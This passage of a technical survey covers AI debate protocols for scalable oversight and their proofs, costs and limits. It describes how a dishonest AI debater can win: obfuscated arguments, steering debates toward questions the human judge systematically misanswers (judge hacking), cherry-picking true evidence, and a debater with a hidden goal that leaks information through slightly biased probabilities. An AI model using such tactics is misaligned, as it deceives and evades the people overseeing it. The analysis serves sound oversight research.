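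A single AI isn't enough for fragile computations. Theorists have known since the early 1990s how one untrusted program can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true PSPACE statement, but those methods need a mathematical description of every step and fail when some steps are questions to a black box, or oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-program method can work for all computations of this kind. If the result depends on every oracle answer, a judge with only one AI has to check them all. An opponent who knows where the error is can point it out, so the judge doesn't have to check every answer. This is the main theoretical reason for having a second debater.

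### The argument has to be complete

B can only point to a step that A has written down. Two passages of a contract may each be harmless but contradict each other, and notes on individual passages wouldn't reveal the contradiction. A would also have to state, as a separate step, that the two are compatible. If any two of the 5,000 passages might conflict, A has to write about 12.5 million extra steps and B has to check them all, although the lawyer still reads only one.

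*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this burden with a programmer whose code is under review. The programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debates in the 2018 style require less work because the debaters spell out only the part in dispute, but this leaves the honest side exposed to obfuscated arguments.

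Some correct answers may have no complete argument that people could check, even with a great deal of time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI might reach conclusions of this kind. Finding an argument can also be much harder than writing it out. When the debater has to propose a solution as well as defend it, the theorem's time limit applies to an honest A who already has the solution and its justification. An honest A who can't find them loses, even though the answer is correct. A false claim still can't win, so the protocol errs towards rejecting. That is usually the safer mistake when someone wants approval for a contract or a piece of code, but not when an attacker wants a rejection.

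### When people disagree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another version of the protocol for questions on which people may disagree, as when two competent lawyers read the same clause differently. In this version, the oracle's answer is that of a randomly chosen person. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and one step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A states that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. If B disputes this, the judge asks many people, and A wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

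For each undisputed step, the debaters draw an outcome at random using the probability that A stated. Neither may choose the outcome, because a liar could pick outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely conclusion, as Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. Each debater contributes a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, which is random as long as at least one debater chose randomly.

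Small errors in the probabilities can still add up over many steps. The theorem limits this with a number K, so that if no probability changes by more than δ, the chance that the whole process ends in "yes" must change by less than K times δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of a population's yes-or-no answers, which barely moves when a few answers change, with whether the number of yeses is odd or even, which flips when a single answer changes.

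Under this condition, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 against an opponent with unlimited computing time. The number of people the judge has to ask is again "constant", meaning it doesn't depend on T. The paper's formula for this number is 192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, d is 150, and the judge needs about 19.9 million answers to a single question, using the natural logarithm. The paper doesn't state the base, but the error bound in the proof uses powers of e, so the natural logarithm is the right one. With base 2, the figure would be 28.7 million.

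The constants are consistent with the proof. When K is 1, the judge has to estimate the share of people who say yes to within 1/1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points. With 19.9 million answers, the proof's inequality limits the chance of a larger error to 2%. The 150 comes from the allowances for mistakes. When the correct answer is no, the process may output yes up to 1/3 of the time, wrongly stated probabilities add 1/150, and sampling errors add 1/25 and 1/50, for a total of exactly 2/5.

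Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, would reduce the sample to about 3.3 million, so some of the excess comes from a loose proof. The theorem also has a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, this version covers the protocol's correctness and measures time only by the number of queries to the oracle. Its constants differ somewhat from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the Lean ones when in doubt.

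A constant can be very large. With K = 1, the debate would need no more than 20 million human judgments, even for a process that involves a trillion. For a process with 5,000 judgments, that limit is about 4,000 times the number needed to carry it out in full.

The contract is a much worse case, because one rejected passage is enough for the whole contract to be rejected. For the process to approve a faultless contract two times in three, reviewers would have to approve each good passage about 99.992% of the time. Even a tiny drop in that rate would change the outcome, so K is in the thousands. The number of answers the judge needs grows with K², so it would be more than a million times as large as before. If a panel voted on each passage, K would be much smaller, since a few odd opinions would no longer change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy for making human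 judgments robust.

If the honest debater has a 3/5 chance of winning, the attacker also has up to a 40% chance of winning each debate, which is far too high if the attacker can keep trying. The usual remedy is to repeat the debate and take the majority result. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 65 debates, or as many as 1.3 billion answers when K is 1.

### How little the judge has to read

A debate takes human effort both to answer questions and to read what the debaters wrote. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge can read, from the question and the debate together, and still be sure of the right verdict.

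The debate is about a question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. If there are s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which one Bob means, then three more bits for that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with 2^30 gates, or about a billion, the judge reads at most 33 bits of a transcript more than a billion bits long.

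There is also a lower limit. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, or at most three fewer if it chooses at random what to read. For a question of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20. The paper's conclusion gives 20 as roughly what a judge needs for an input of that size, however complex the problem, but this leaves out a constant factor. A circuit with n³ gates would raise the upper limit only to 63 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows only in proportion to log n for everything in PSPACE, and even for a slightly larger class that allows some fixed extra help for each length of question.

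Counting bits makes the judge's task look a little easier than it may be. Thirty of the 33 bits only identify the place to check, and the other three belong to a logic gate that anyone can check in a moment. A disputed step in a contract may be a paragraph that takes careful thought. The PSPACE result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, although for a given circuit, an honest Bob only needs to run the circuit. The paper leaves open how the count changes when some steps depend on human values.

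### What the theorems guarantee

When judgments are exact, the theorem implies that E(P, a, h) is zero for every a, once h is large enough to cover about T log T steps. Giving the attacker a billion times more computing power doesn't increase the amount the honest side needs. The rules fix the maximum length of the argument beforehand, so the attacker can't overwhelm the opponent with a longer one. Repeated attempts don't help, because each has zero chance of success. When judgments are noisy, the attacker's chance of success is at most 40% per debate, and repeating the debate before reaching a verdict can lower that limit. The computation required depends heavily on K.

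The 2023 theorem makes a very strong, absolute claim, but it requires one debater to be honest. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The theorem answers the objection about ability, since the honest debater can be vastly weaker than the liar. It doesn't rule out two liars who leave each other's mistakes unchallenged. It shows that an honest strategy would beat them, which creates an incentive for honesty in training, but it doesn't show that training will find that strategy.

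The honest debater must also be able to carry out the whole check. In the contract example, an honest debater who could check only a random half of the passages would miss a single faulty one half the time, and E would be 50%. Both debaters must be able to predict what people would say about any step. They also need access to the same material, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker with private documents. Persuasive skill and practice against the judge make no difference in the model, because the judge's answer on the disputed step counts as the truth.

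## Proofs that limit how far a conclusion may hang on one weak point

Doubly-efficient debate protects an honest debater against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but only if the debaters can write out the whole argument. When the argument is too long, they have to split the main claim into parts, pick one part, and repeat the process on it, as in the 2018 debate about counting primes. A dishonest debater can then win without being any stronger than the honest one.

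### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials of debate with human debaters and judges. The dishonest side could often produce obfuscated arguments, which both debaters knew were wrong without being able to find the error.

A calculation can prove that a number has smaller factors without finding them. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 must have smaller factors, but the calculation doesn't reveal that they are 7 and 13. A computer can quickly run a refined version of this test on a number with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors of such a number can be very hard, and the security of RSA, a common form of encryption, depends on that difficulty.

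Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, is itself prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs a primality test, so he knows that she is wrong about one range. He doesn't know which, because neither of them can factor the number. He guesses a range, she divides it into ten, and he guesses again. To prove her wrong, he has to guess correctly about 308 times in a row. If he guesses wrong even once, Alice is defending a true statement and wins, without needing to know the factors.

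The judge can't solve this by siding with whoever suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can claim that an honest argument has one. If Bob proves that the test is reliable, Alice can insist that one of his steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which. Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step holds up when someone checks it, and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is that a flaw remains.

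Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring example to defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that a proof about the test is much easier to check than a claim about factors. Failing to find a flaw in the proof would then count for more than failing to find one in the claim. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, every physics question they were studying allowed an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one.

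The honest arguments were long and fragile too. In one, the debaters had laid out less than half the argument and already had about 30 parts. Where they disagreed most about a part they hadn't broken down further, one debater was 96% sure of it and the other nearly 100%. Differences this small can decide the whole question, because 30 independent steps that are each 96% likely to be right have only a 29% chance of all being right. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

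They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts at random would turn up a flaw if its conclusion were wrong. The argument must therefore be either short or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many of its parts are wrong. Later protocols rely on robustness.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Bob now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to say where his estimates are wrong.

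1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The rules draw "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts. Together, these imply a new probability for the whole claim.
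4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one part to pursue. Bob's probability for that part becomes his current estimate, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining part is true. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between the judge's answer and Bob's estimate.

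Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes in each round are ρ (rho) times those of the round before, where ρ is an agreed limit on how sensitive the argument may be. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the whole claim has at most a ρ times ε chance of being wrong.

In the factoring debate, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and the judge can check the range. She gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that she is right and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that the range contains the factor, so on average she gains nothing. She could profit only if she knew more about where the factor is than Bob's estimates reflect, and in this debate she has no such knowledge.

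The theorem covers both an honest and a dishonest Alice. Completeness means that if an honest Alice can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average with d levels of splitting, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If Bob misstates his first estimate, he must either correct himself in a later round and be penalized for the inconsistency, or keep lying until the judge exposes him. Because the stakes keep rising, he loses at least ρ times what the first lie gained him. Without stability, he could replace one large lie about the whole claim with many tiny ones about its parts and lose almost nothing.

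Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, some honest Bob can limit her average reward to roughly her share of correct answers multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers 80% of questions correctly, she earns at most about 80% of what an honest Alice is sure to earn, so training that maximises her reward pushes her towards correct answers. This half of the theorem doesn't require her arguments to be stable, so she gains nothing from obfuscation.

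The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem. The definition of stability had limited how much each part's probability could change given the answers to other parts, when it should have limited the change in each part's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake.

### The estimator has to keep up with the attacker

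Doubly-efficient debate has one honest strategy that works against every attack, whereas an honest Bob in prover-estimator debate may need a different strategy for each Alice. Prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

The proof constructs Bob's strategy by first assigning equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever Alice's strategy could detect a systematic error in his estimates, the proof adjusts them, and after a limited number of adjustments the remaining errors are too small for her to exploit. The resulting strategy consults a copy of Alice's strategy many times to produce each estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment compares the estimates with the true answers, which would take exponential time to find. The proof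 shows that a good estimator exists, but training has to find one another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

They describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, which is true in the usual complexity-theory sense that the ratio between them doesn't grow as Alice becomes more powerful. But the ratio can be huge. With five parts per split, three levels and a ρ of 2, the theorem's formula gives about 3.8 trillion steps per bit of the question to guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, assuming she has stable arguments for almost all of them. Bob may have to run Alice's strategy at any of these steps. The formula also leaves out an unstated constant factor. However, it gives only an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need far less.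 With ten parts per split, the figure would be about 65,000 times larger, mainly because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers.

The theorem limits E(P, a, h) only when h exceeds a by some factor, so if the attacker doubles its computing power, the honest side has to double its own. This requirement is reasonable in training, where the developer controls both debaters and can give Bob access to a copy of Alice. It is much less reasonable when an outside party with a thousand times the honest side's budget argues a case using a private model, and the theorem gives no protection against such an attacker.

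It is also an average over questions drawn from a fixed source, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which question to dispute.

### Measuring how delicate an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces this average with a guarantee for every question. It covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but Bob can use its measure of their sensitivity to decide where to look.

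In its example, part of an AI agent's social science research relies on a statistical assumption. Both sides agree to accept the assumption if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 400 of 600 papers pass. If the assumption fails this test, at most 300 papers pass, so Alice is wrong about at least 100 of her 400. Even if Bob knows nothing about the subject, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim by picking one of the 400 at random. In this case, ρ is 4.

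Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 pass. If she is wrong about one, she loses her majority, and checking one of the 50 at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake. Here ρ is 50.

The general definition gives each part of the argument a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the parts, which complexity theorists call the fractional block sensitivity. For the 400 papers, it takes 100 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/100 and ρ is 4. For the 50 papers, a single error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. For a contract with 5,000 passages that all have to be right, ρ is 5,000.

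This is the same quantity as the limit in prover-estimator debate. A liar with 400 papers could choose 100 of them at random to misrepresent. Each paper then has a 1 in 4 chance of being misrepresented, but the conclusion is certain to be false, a probability four times as high. If the liar instead misrepresented one of 50 papers at random, the chance for each paper would be 2%, and the conclusion would still be certain to be false. A high ρ means that a liar can make the conclusion much more likely to be false than any one paper is to be misrepresented.

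The guarantee doesn't cover the rule for combining the parts. Suppose a company pays for 200 competent studies of whichever narrow question suits it, and the judge agrees that each is correct and supports the claim. The company may then have a majority even though Bob has no false statement to find. Both sides have to agree on a rule that this kind of spending can't distort, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for choosing one.

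### Catching a lie by random checks

Before the debate starts, the two sides agree on a limit for ρ and on the number of levels, d.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into parts and gives an answer for each. Under the agreed rule, these answers must imply her answer to the whole.
3. Bob works out the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above the limit, she loses immediately.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and they return to step 2 for that part.
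5. After d levels, the judge answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer is the same.

To prove that this catches a lie, suppose Alice's answer to the current question is wrong. Her answers to the parts imply it, so they can't all be right. Correcting the wrong ones would overturn her conclusion, so by definition they have a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the parts add up to at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer. Alice then has to defend that answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. The chance that she is still defending a wrong answer when they reach the judge, and therefore loses, is at least 1/ρ^d.

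This bound holds however clever Alice is and however much computing power she has, as long as she commits to her answers before Bob picks and can't predict his choice. If she could predict it, she would put the false answers elsewhere.

A single run may have a low chance of catching Alice if she lies, but the two sides can repeat the debate. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her parts and stays below the limit, she never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim. To catch a liar with 95% probability, the two sides need enough runs, n, that (1 − 1/ρ^d)^n is at most 0.05.

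| Levels (d) | Runs needed when ρ is 4 | Runs needed when ρ is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 149 |
| 2 | 47 | 7,488 |
| 3 | 191 | about 374,000 |

Suppose each split has 99 parts. After three levels there are 970,299 questions, and the judge could also settle the matter by answering them all. If Alice claims 66 of the 99 parts at each level, ρ is just under 4, and 191 runs with one judgment each are enough. If she claims only 50, the protocol needs more than a third as many judgments as answering every question.

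When ρ is 4, the honest side can reduce E to 5% with 191 runs at three levels, or to 0.5% with 337, no matter how many resources the attacker uses. Prover-estimator debate can't support an absolute claim of this kind. The honest strategy is also the same against every opponent, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this should make training more stable.

The work required depends on which side is honest. An honest Bob only has to calculate the weights, which is easy for a majority vote but can take more work for a complicated rule. An honest Alice has to know the answer to every part she lists, which comes to 297 answers per run with 99 parts at each of three levels.

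Since an honest Bob needs no expertise, a judge with a source of random numbers could almost do his job. Chen and colleagues use a similar method to check a single AI when the computation is robust. If the computation's result stays the same despite errors in 1% of the judgments, for example, ρ is at most 100. Their method needs a full description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can decide how to split each part when the debate reaches it.

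Chen and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee for such computations. The first holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power. The second requires less communication and less work from the judge, but relies on cryptography to stop the AI from changing its answers after it learns what the judge will check. This second guarantee holds only against an AI that runs in polynomial time, so an attacker with enough computing power to break the cryptography could get away with a lie.

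### Why a better protocol can't avoid the cost

The number of checks grows quickly with ρ. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can be much more efficient if the only way to learn what people would say about something is to ask them.

If a checker has time to look at only ten of the 50 papers, then however the checker chooses them, at least one paper has no more than a 20% chance of being chosen. An attacker who knows the method can make that paper the false one and escape detection at least 80% of the time. The full proof extends this to d levels. If the sensitivity at every split is at least ρ, a checker who asks m questions can be at most m/ρ^d more likely to accept a true argument than some false one that looks the same.

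A checker who always accepts true arguments and catches 95% of false ones must therefore ask at least 0.95 × ρ^d questions. With three levels (d = 3), the minimum is 61 questions when ρ is 4 and 118,750 when ρ is 50. The protocol needs about three times as many in both cases.

The limit applies to the total number of questions Bob and the judge ask, so they can't avoid it by dividing the work differently. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge answers only one question, but Bob may have to examine all 970,299 endpoints before he knows which one to dispute. For an argument of this sensitivity, the honest side must do a minimum amount of work, even if the attacker does almost none.

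The theorem assumes that Bob has no shortcut. In practice, an experienced reviewer may suspect the right paper after reading its title, and Bob may be able to solve many of the problems Alice can. The paper leaves open whether a protocol could take advantage of this. The factoring example is a reason not to count on it, because both sides there have the same knowledge and it doesn't help them find the flaw.

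### Correct arguments that lose

If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, an honest Alice who says so has a ρ of 50. If the limit is 4, she loses at once. She may be able to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and one is enough. If she can't, the protocol rejects a correct answer.

Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend as erring on the side of safety. The protocol can't distinguish a correct but delicate argument from a false one, so it has to reject both. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being exactly right. This is persuasive for a literature survey, because a majority of one would convince few people anyway.

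The argument is less persuasive for mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. Splitting a proof in half gives a ρ of only 2, because both halves have to be correct, but a proof with 1,024 steps takes ten splits, so each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a single error. A 95% chance of catching it takes 3,067 runs, which is slower than reading the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical claims separately, by requiring computer-checkable proofs, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

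Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't rest on arguments short or robust enough for debate. They thought experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer but could never write out their reasoning in steps that a layperson can check, because their confidence comes from experience and intuition.

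As in doubly-efficient debate, rejecting correct answers helps an attacker who wants a rejection. If the only available argument for a new drug's safety is delicate, a competitor can get it rejected just by pointing this out. Raising the limit from 4 to 50 would let many more correct arguments through, but with three levels, checking would take about 2,000 times as much work.

### Comparing the guarantees

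In the table, T is the number of steps in a fully written-out argument, and K measures how much small errors in people's judgments can shift the result. All the guarantees treat the judge's answers as the truth.

| Protocol | Who may have unlimited computing power | What the honest side must spend | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (Irving and colleagues) | Both sides | Unlimited computing power for the hardest questions | Worst case |
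| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The dishonest side | About T log T steps, or K² times as many when people disagree | Worst case |
| Debate with few bits read (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Both sides | Unlimited computing power for the hardest questions, though the judge reads only about log n bits | Worst case |
| Single AI without an opponent (Chen and colleagues) | A dishonest AI, except in the version that relies on cryptography | Polynomial time for an honest AI, and more checks by the judge the less robust the result is | Worst case |
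| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | A dishonest estimator, but not a dishonest prover | An honest prover must be able to answer every part, and an honest estimator needs more computing power than the prover | Average |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*) | The dishonest side | An honest Alice must answer every part she lists, and an honest Bob needs about 3 × ρ^d runs for 95% detection | Worst case |

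## What the proofs assume about the judge

Each of these protocols ends with the judge answering one or more small questions, and every proof treats those answers as true. If the lawyer in the contract example misreads the comma, the verdict still counts as correct under the theorem.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the judge as a function, H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H outputs a distribution because two people may answer the same question differently. Its only input is the question, so in this model a debater can influence which question reaches the judge but can't flatter the judge, wear them down or change their answer with a speech beforehand.

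The proofs limit the chance of a verdict that conflicts with the judge's answers to small questions. An attacker can get around this limit by finding small questions that the judge already answers wrongly, or by changing the judge's answers. The guarantees don't cover either method, however small the attacker's budget.

### Errors that a second opinion removes

Random mistakes by the judge can ruin a protocol, but correcting them takes little extra work. With three levels and a ρ of 4, for example, the protocol with a sensitivity limit takes 191 runs, because a liar may lose only 1.6% of them. It rejects Alice after a single loss, because an honest Alice never loses if the judge makes no mistakes. A single mistake by the judge could therefore get an honest Alice rejected.

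Suppose the judge gives the wrong final answer in 1% of runs, independently at random. An honest Alice loses 1% of her runs, while a liar may lose only about 2.5%. The honest Alice's chance of winning all 191 runs is 0.99^191, or about 15%, so the protocol rejects her correct answer about 85% of the time.

One remedy is to count losses and reject Alice once she reaches 13. Over 770 runs, this keeps the chance of a wrong verdict below 5% whether she is honest or lying. It takes four times as many runs, and whoever sets the threshold has to know how often the judge errs.

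It takes much less work to ask a second judge whenever Alice loses, and count the loss only if both judges agree. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly rule against an honest Alice only once in 10,000 runs. Over 191 runs, the protocol then rejects her about 2% of the time and still catches a liar almost 95% of the time. When Alice is honest, the second judge answers about two questions across all 191 runs.

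### Errors that repetition confirms

Systematic errors are mistakes that judges make every time they see the same question, perhaps because it is easy to misread. A second judge who shares the error will confirm it. If 1% of an honest Alice's runs end in questions of this kind, she still fails about 85% of the time, no matter how many judges hear each question.

A liar can do much more with systematic errors, because she has some control over where her false statements go. In the earlier example, each claim splits into 99 parts and Alice says that 66 of them hold. If the claim is false, at most 49 parts hold, so she has to lie about at least 17. If she lies about only 17 at each of three levels, she gives false answers to 17³, or 4,913, of the 970,299 possible final questions, about 0.5%. If the judge wrongly agrees with her on exactly those questions, she wins every run. E would then be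 100%, even though the judge would answer about 99.5% of all the questions correctly.

Alice decides how to split each claim, so she can look for a split that puts her lies where the judge is weak. The judge's mistakes would be very unlikely to match her lies by chance. Training searches in the same way, since it reinforces whatever wins. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of training by debate unless the rules restrict the players.

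In doubly-efficient debate, the judge deals with disagreement by asking many people. If 60% of people misread a clause, this measures the misreading precisely but doesn't correct it. The protocol is also sensitive to small changes in people's answers. When K is 1, it rules against debater A if the share A stated differs from the measured share by 1/600 or more, so an attacker who could shift people's answers by a quarter of a percentage point would make an honest statement fail almost every time. The manipulative arguments that Liu and colleagues tested had a far larger effect, but on verdicts about whole debates rather than single steps.

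### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

UK AISI proposes a protocol that tolerates some systematic human errors, even if no one knows which questions they affect. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also picks a rule that marks some questions as unreliable, up to a share ε of μ. Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any he likes. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that would survive any set of mistakes of that size. Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob could use only rules he can describe efficiently. UK AISI expects a weaker guarantee to be possible in that case but isn't confident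 of it.

Bob can't write out a rule for every possible question either. UK AISI's solution is to freeze a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Cliff says whether to reject each question. He starts from the same frozen state every time, so earlier questions can't affect his answer. Trying Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. The drawback is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance.

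Choosing μ is a harder problem. It could describe the questions people normally face or those that trained debaters send to the judge, and the two may have little in common. If people are right about 99% of ordinary questions, debaters may still learn to send the judge mostly questions from the other 1%. A developer can see which questions its own debaters produce, but still has to assume an error rate for those questions. An outside attacker might steer the debate towards different ones.

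A reader of the post raised the opposite problem, using the question of whether a particular computer program ever stops running. If μ covers all programs, only a tiny fraction of its questions are relevant to this one. Bob could mark them all as unreliable, leaving Alice nothing to argue with. The same could happen with the contract, because questions about its 5,000 passages are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about contracts. A broad μ would therefore make the protocol reject obviously correct answers.

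Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion in the replies is to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, then compare their answers with the judge's. This gives some idea of ε, but only if μ is known and the larger teams don't share the judge's mistakes. The other suggestion is to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. This finds roughly the largest ε at which the debates are still useful, but the judge's error rate may require a much larger one.

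### When a jury helps

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) called for solutions to this problem. According to Carro and colleagues, they raise four open questions about juries: how well jurors' confidence matches their accuracy, how diverse the jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI models. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve an error that most jurors share, and that adding jurors of the same kind won't help.

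A small made-up example shows why. Three jurors vote, and each is always wrong about 10% of questions and always right about the rest.

| Where the jurors' mistakes fall | Questions the majority gets wrong | How often an attacker wins by choosing the question |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same questions | 10% | 100% |
| Independently of one another | 2.8% | 100% |
| Never two on the same question | 0% | 0% |

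When jurors make mistakes independently, the average error falls by almost three quarters, but an attacker who knows the jurors can still win every time by using the 2.8% of questions that fool a majority. Voudouris and co-authors consider this kind of worst case crucial, and ask how a jury performs on the claims that an adversary can steer the debate towards. In theory, diversity helps because fewer questions fool a majority, so an attacker has to search longer to find one and may be unable to build a case that leads to it. But diversity supports an absolute claim only if the attacker can't reach any such question.

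A larger jury can help the attacker. If each of seven jurors independently has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority is right 87% of the time. But if the question is misleading enough to reduce each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much a vote gains from extra judges. If each of K judges is wrong with probability p, and r is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the vote's error is proportional to

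p(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), seven judges reduce the variance to a seventh of a single judge's. When r is 0.5, they do no better than 1.75 independent judges would, and a jury of any size does no better than two. In the study's tests, the best three-judge jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The formula also describes only random scatter around an average, so it doesn't account for an attacker who picks the questions on which the whole jury tends to be wrong.

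### A judge with limited patience

Even a judge who never makes a mistake may not have time for all the evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model this by treating the world as a list of separate facts, or features. Both debaters know every fact. The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on whatever the debaters reveal, but will hear only 2N facts, so the debaters take turns revealing N each. The model leaves out lies about individual facts, because the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

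Kovařík and Carey prove that when each debater has N turns, optimal play leads to the true answer if that answer depends on no more than N facts, because the honest debater can reveal them all without any help. Suppose an alibi depends on three facts: a ticket, a photograph of the passenger and a station clock that was an hour slow. With three turns, the honest debater can establish all of them. With only two, one fact is missing, and the opponent can fill its own turns with trivia. Kovařík and Carey list this kind of stalling among the incentives their model captures.

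The judge's limited patience also lets two debaters hide the truth using only true statements. Suppose the question is what share of 100 customers were satisfied, and the judge initially thinks that each is as likely to be satisfied as not. Each debater can reveal five customers. The one arguing for a high figure shows five satisfied customers, and the other shows five dissatisfied ones. The judge's estimate stays at 50%, whether 95 of the customers were satisfied or only five. Knowing that the debaters chose their examples wouldn't help the judge much, because they would show five of each in both cases. The theorem guarantees the right answer only if each debater gets 100 turns, enough to go through every customer.

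The debate about counting primes avoids this because Alice commits to a total and Bob can trace any error to a single number. Most ordinary arguments lack this structure. Kovařík and Carey's model better describes the judge's situation when debaters present the evidence that suits them, as lawyers and most experimental debaters do.

### True statements with a second purpose

A debater can also help the judge reach the right verdict while influencing the judge about something else. Suppose two AIs debate whether a bridge design is safe. The design is safe and the honest side wins, but that side had dozens of true facts to choose from and kept choosing ones that flatter a particular steelmaker. The engineer judging the debate reaches the correct verdict but also comes to favour that steelmaker. E doesn't measure this influence, because the verdict was correct.

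*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater that aims to win the debate and also has a hidden goal. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where Φ (phi) is its chance of winning, Ψ (psi) measures its success at the hidden goal, and λ (lambda) is the weight it puts on that goal. It considers only strategies that keep Φ above a set level. When several strategies win about equally often, it can choose the one that best serves the hidden goal.

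They apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate for questions on which people disagree. In each round, debater A states the probability that a step will come out as "yes", and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies. Suppose A knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question, Q. A can state every probability slightly too high if the answer to Q is yes and slightly too low if it is no. Ψ is then the mutual information between Q and what the judge sees, which is the number of bits the debate reveals about Q. Each round reveals very little, in proportion to the square of the inaccuracy, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until the debate has fully revealed the answer to Q.

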